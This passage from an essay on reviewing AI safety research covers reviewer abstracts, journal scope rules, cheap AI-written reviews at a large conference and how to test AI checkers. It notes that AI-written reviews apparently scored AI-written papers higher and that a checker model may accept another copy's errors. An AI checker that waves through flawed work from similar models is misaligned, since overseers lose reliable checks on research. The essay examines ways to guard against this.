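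One reviewer would also write a "reviewer abstract" describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, which would appear beside the authors' own abstract. Authors who disliked it could try to persuade the reviewers or editors to change it, or they could withdraw the paper. Readers would find it more easily than Anthropic's invited commentaries, which are in separate documents. The organisers tried the format at the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, where reviewing cost about $850 per paper, and reported very little conflict between authors and reviewers. They did not report whether the payments or abstracts had led to better reviews.

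The journal won't review most of the findings that companies cite in safety arguments, because a paper's main claim must matter beyond the particular model it studied. Editors will reject interpretability results without review if they report what researchers found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". A theorem about when activation patching misleads would fit, but an account of one circuit in GPT-2 or an audit of Claude's features probably wouldn't. This is reasonable for a journal that wants general knowledge, but regulators also need someone to check claims about particular models.

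### Making AI checks routine

AI agents could make some of these checks easy enough to require. For every submission, they could run the code, compare the results with the paper, look for missing baselines and repeat the experiment on new prompts.

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions a clearly labelled AI review without a score. According to the Alignment Journal, this took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine aspects of quality, with one of the largest gaps in finding technical errors. But 49.4% of reviewers thought the AI had missed things that people would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The survey measured opinions rather than confirmed errors, but at this price even a small benefit would justify the expense.

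The Alignment Journal expects to show human reviewers an AI's report only after they have submitted their own, because a reviewer who reads the AI's report first may check only the issues it raises.

The checker may also make the same mistakes as the authors. Researchers increasingly use AI to write their code and papers, and a second copy of the same model may accept the first copy's choices too readily. At the 2026 interpretability workshop, reviews that looked AI-written gave higher scores to papers that looked AI-written, although this may reflect a shared taste in prose more than shared errors of reasoning. The problem could become severe at *Mirror*, a new interpretability journal in which language models carry out and write up all the research. The Living Library's description of the journal says that later AI systems are meant to learn from its papers, but does not say who checks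 them.

Bai's team hid the original report from the agent that repeats an experiment, so that it couldn't copy the conclusion. A separate agent then compared the two sets of results. This useful precaution would not have helped with the imagined heart attack study, because an agent following the researchers' plan would have calculated the same misleading probability.

Conferences could reduce the risk by using AI checkers from several developers and testing them on studies with deliberate mistakes. Lan and colleagues recommend testing interpretability methods on InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial networks whose circuits are already known. A conference could also use it to test an AI checker, by giving the checker right and wrong accounts of these circuits and publishing how many wrong ones it approved. Readers would then know the checker's error rate, at least for small networks.
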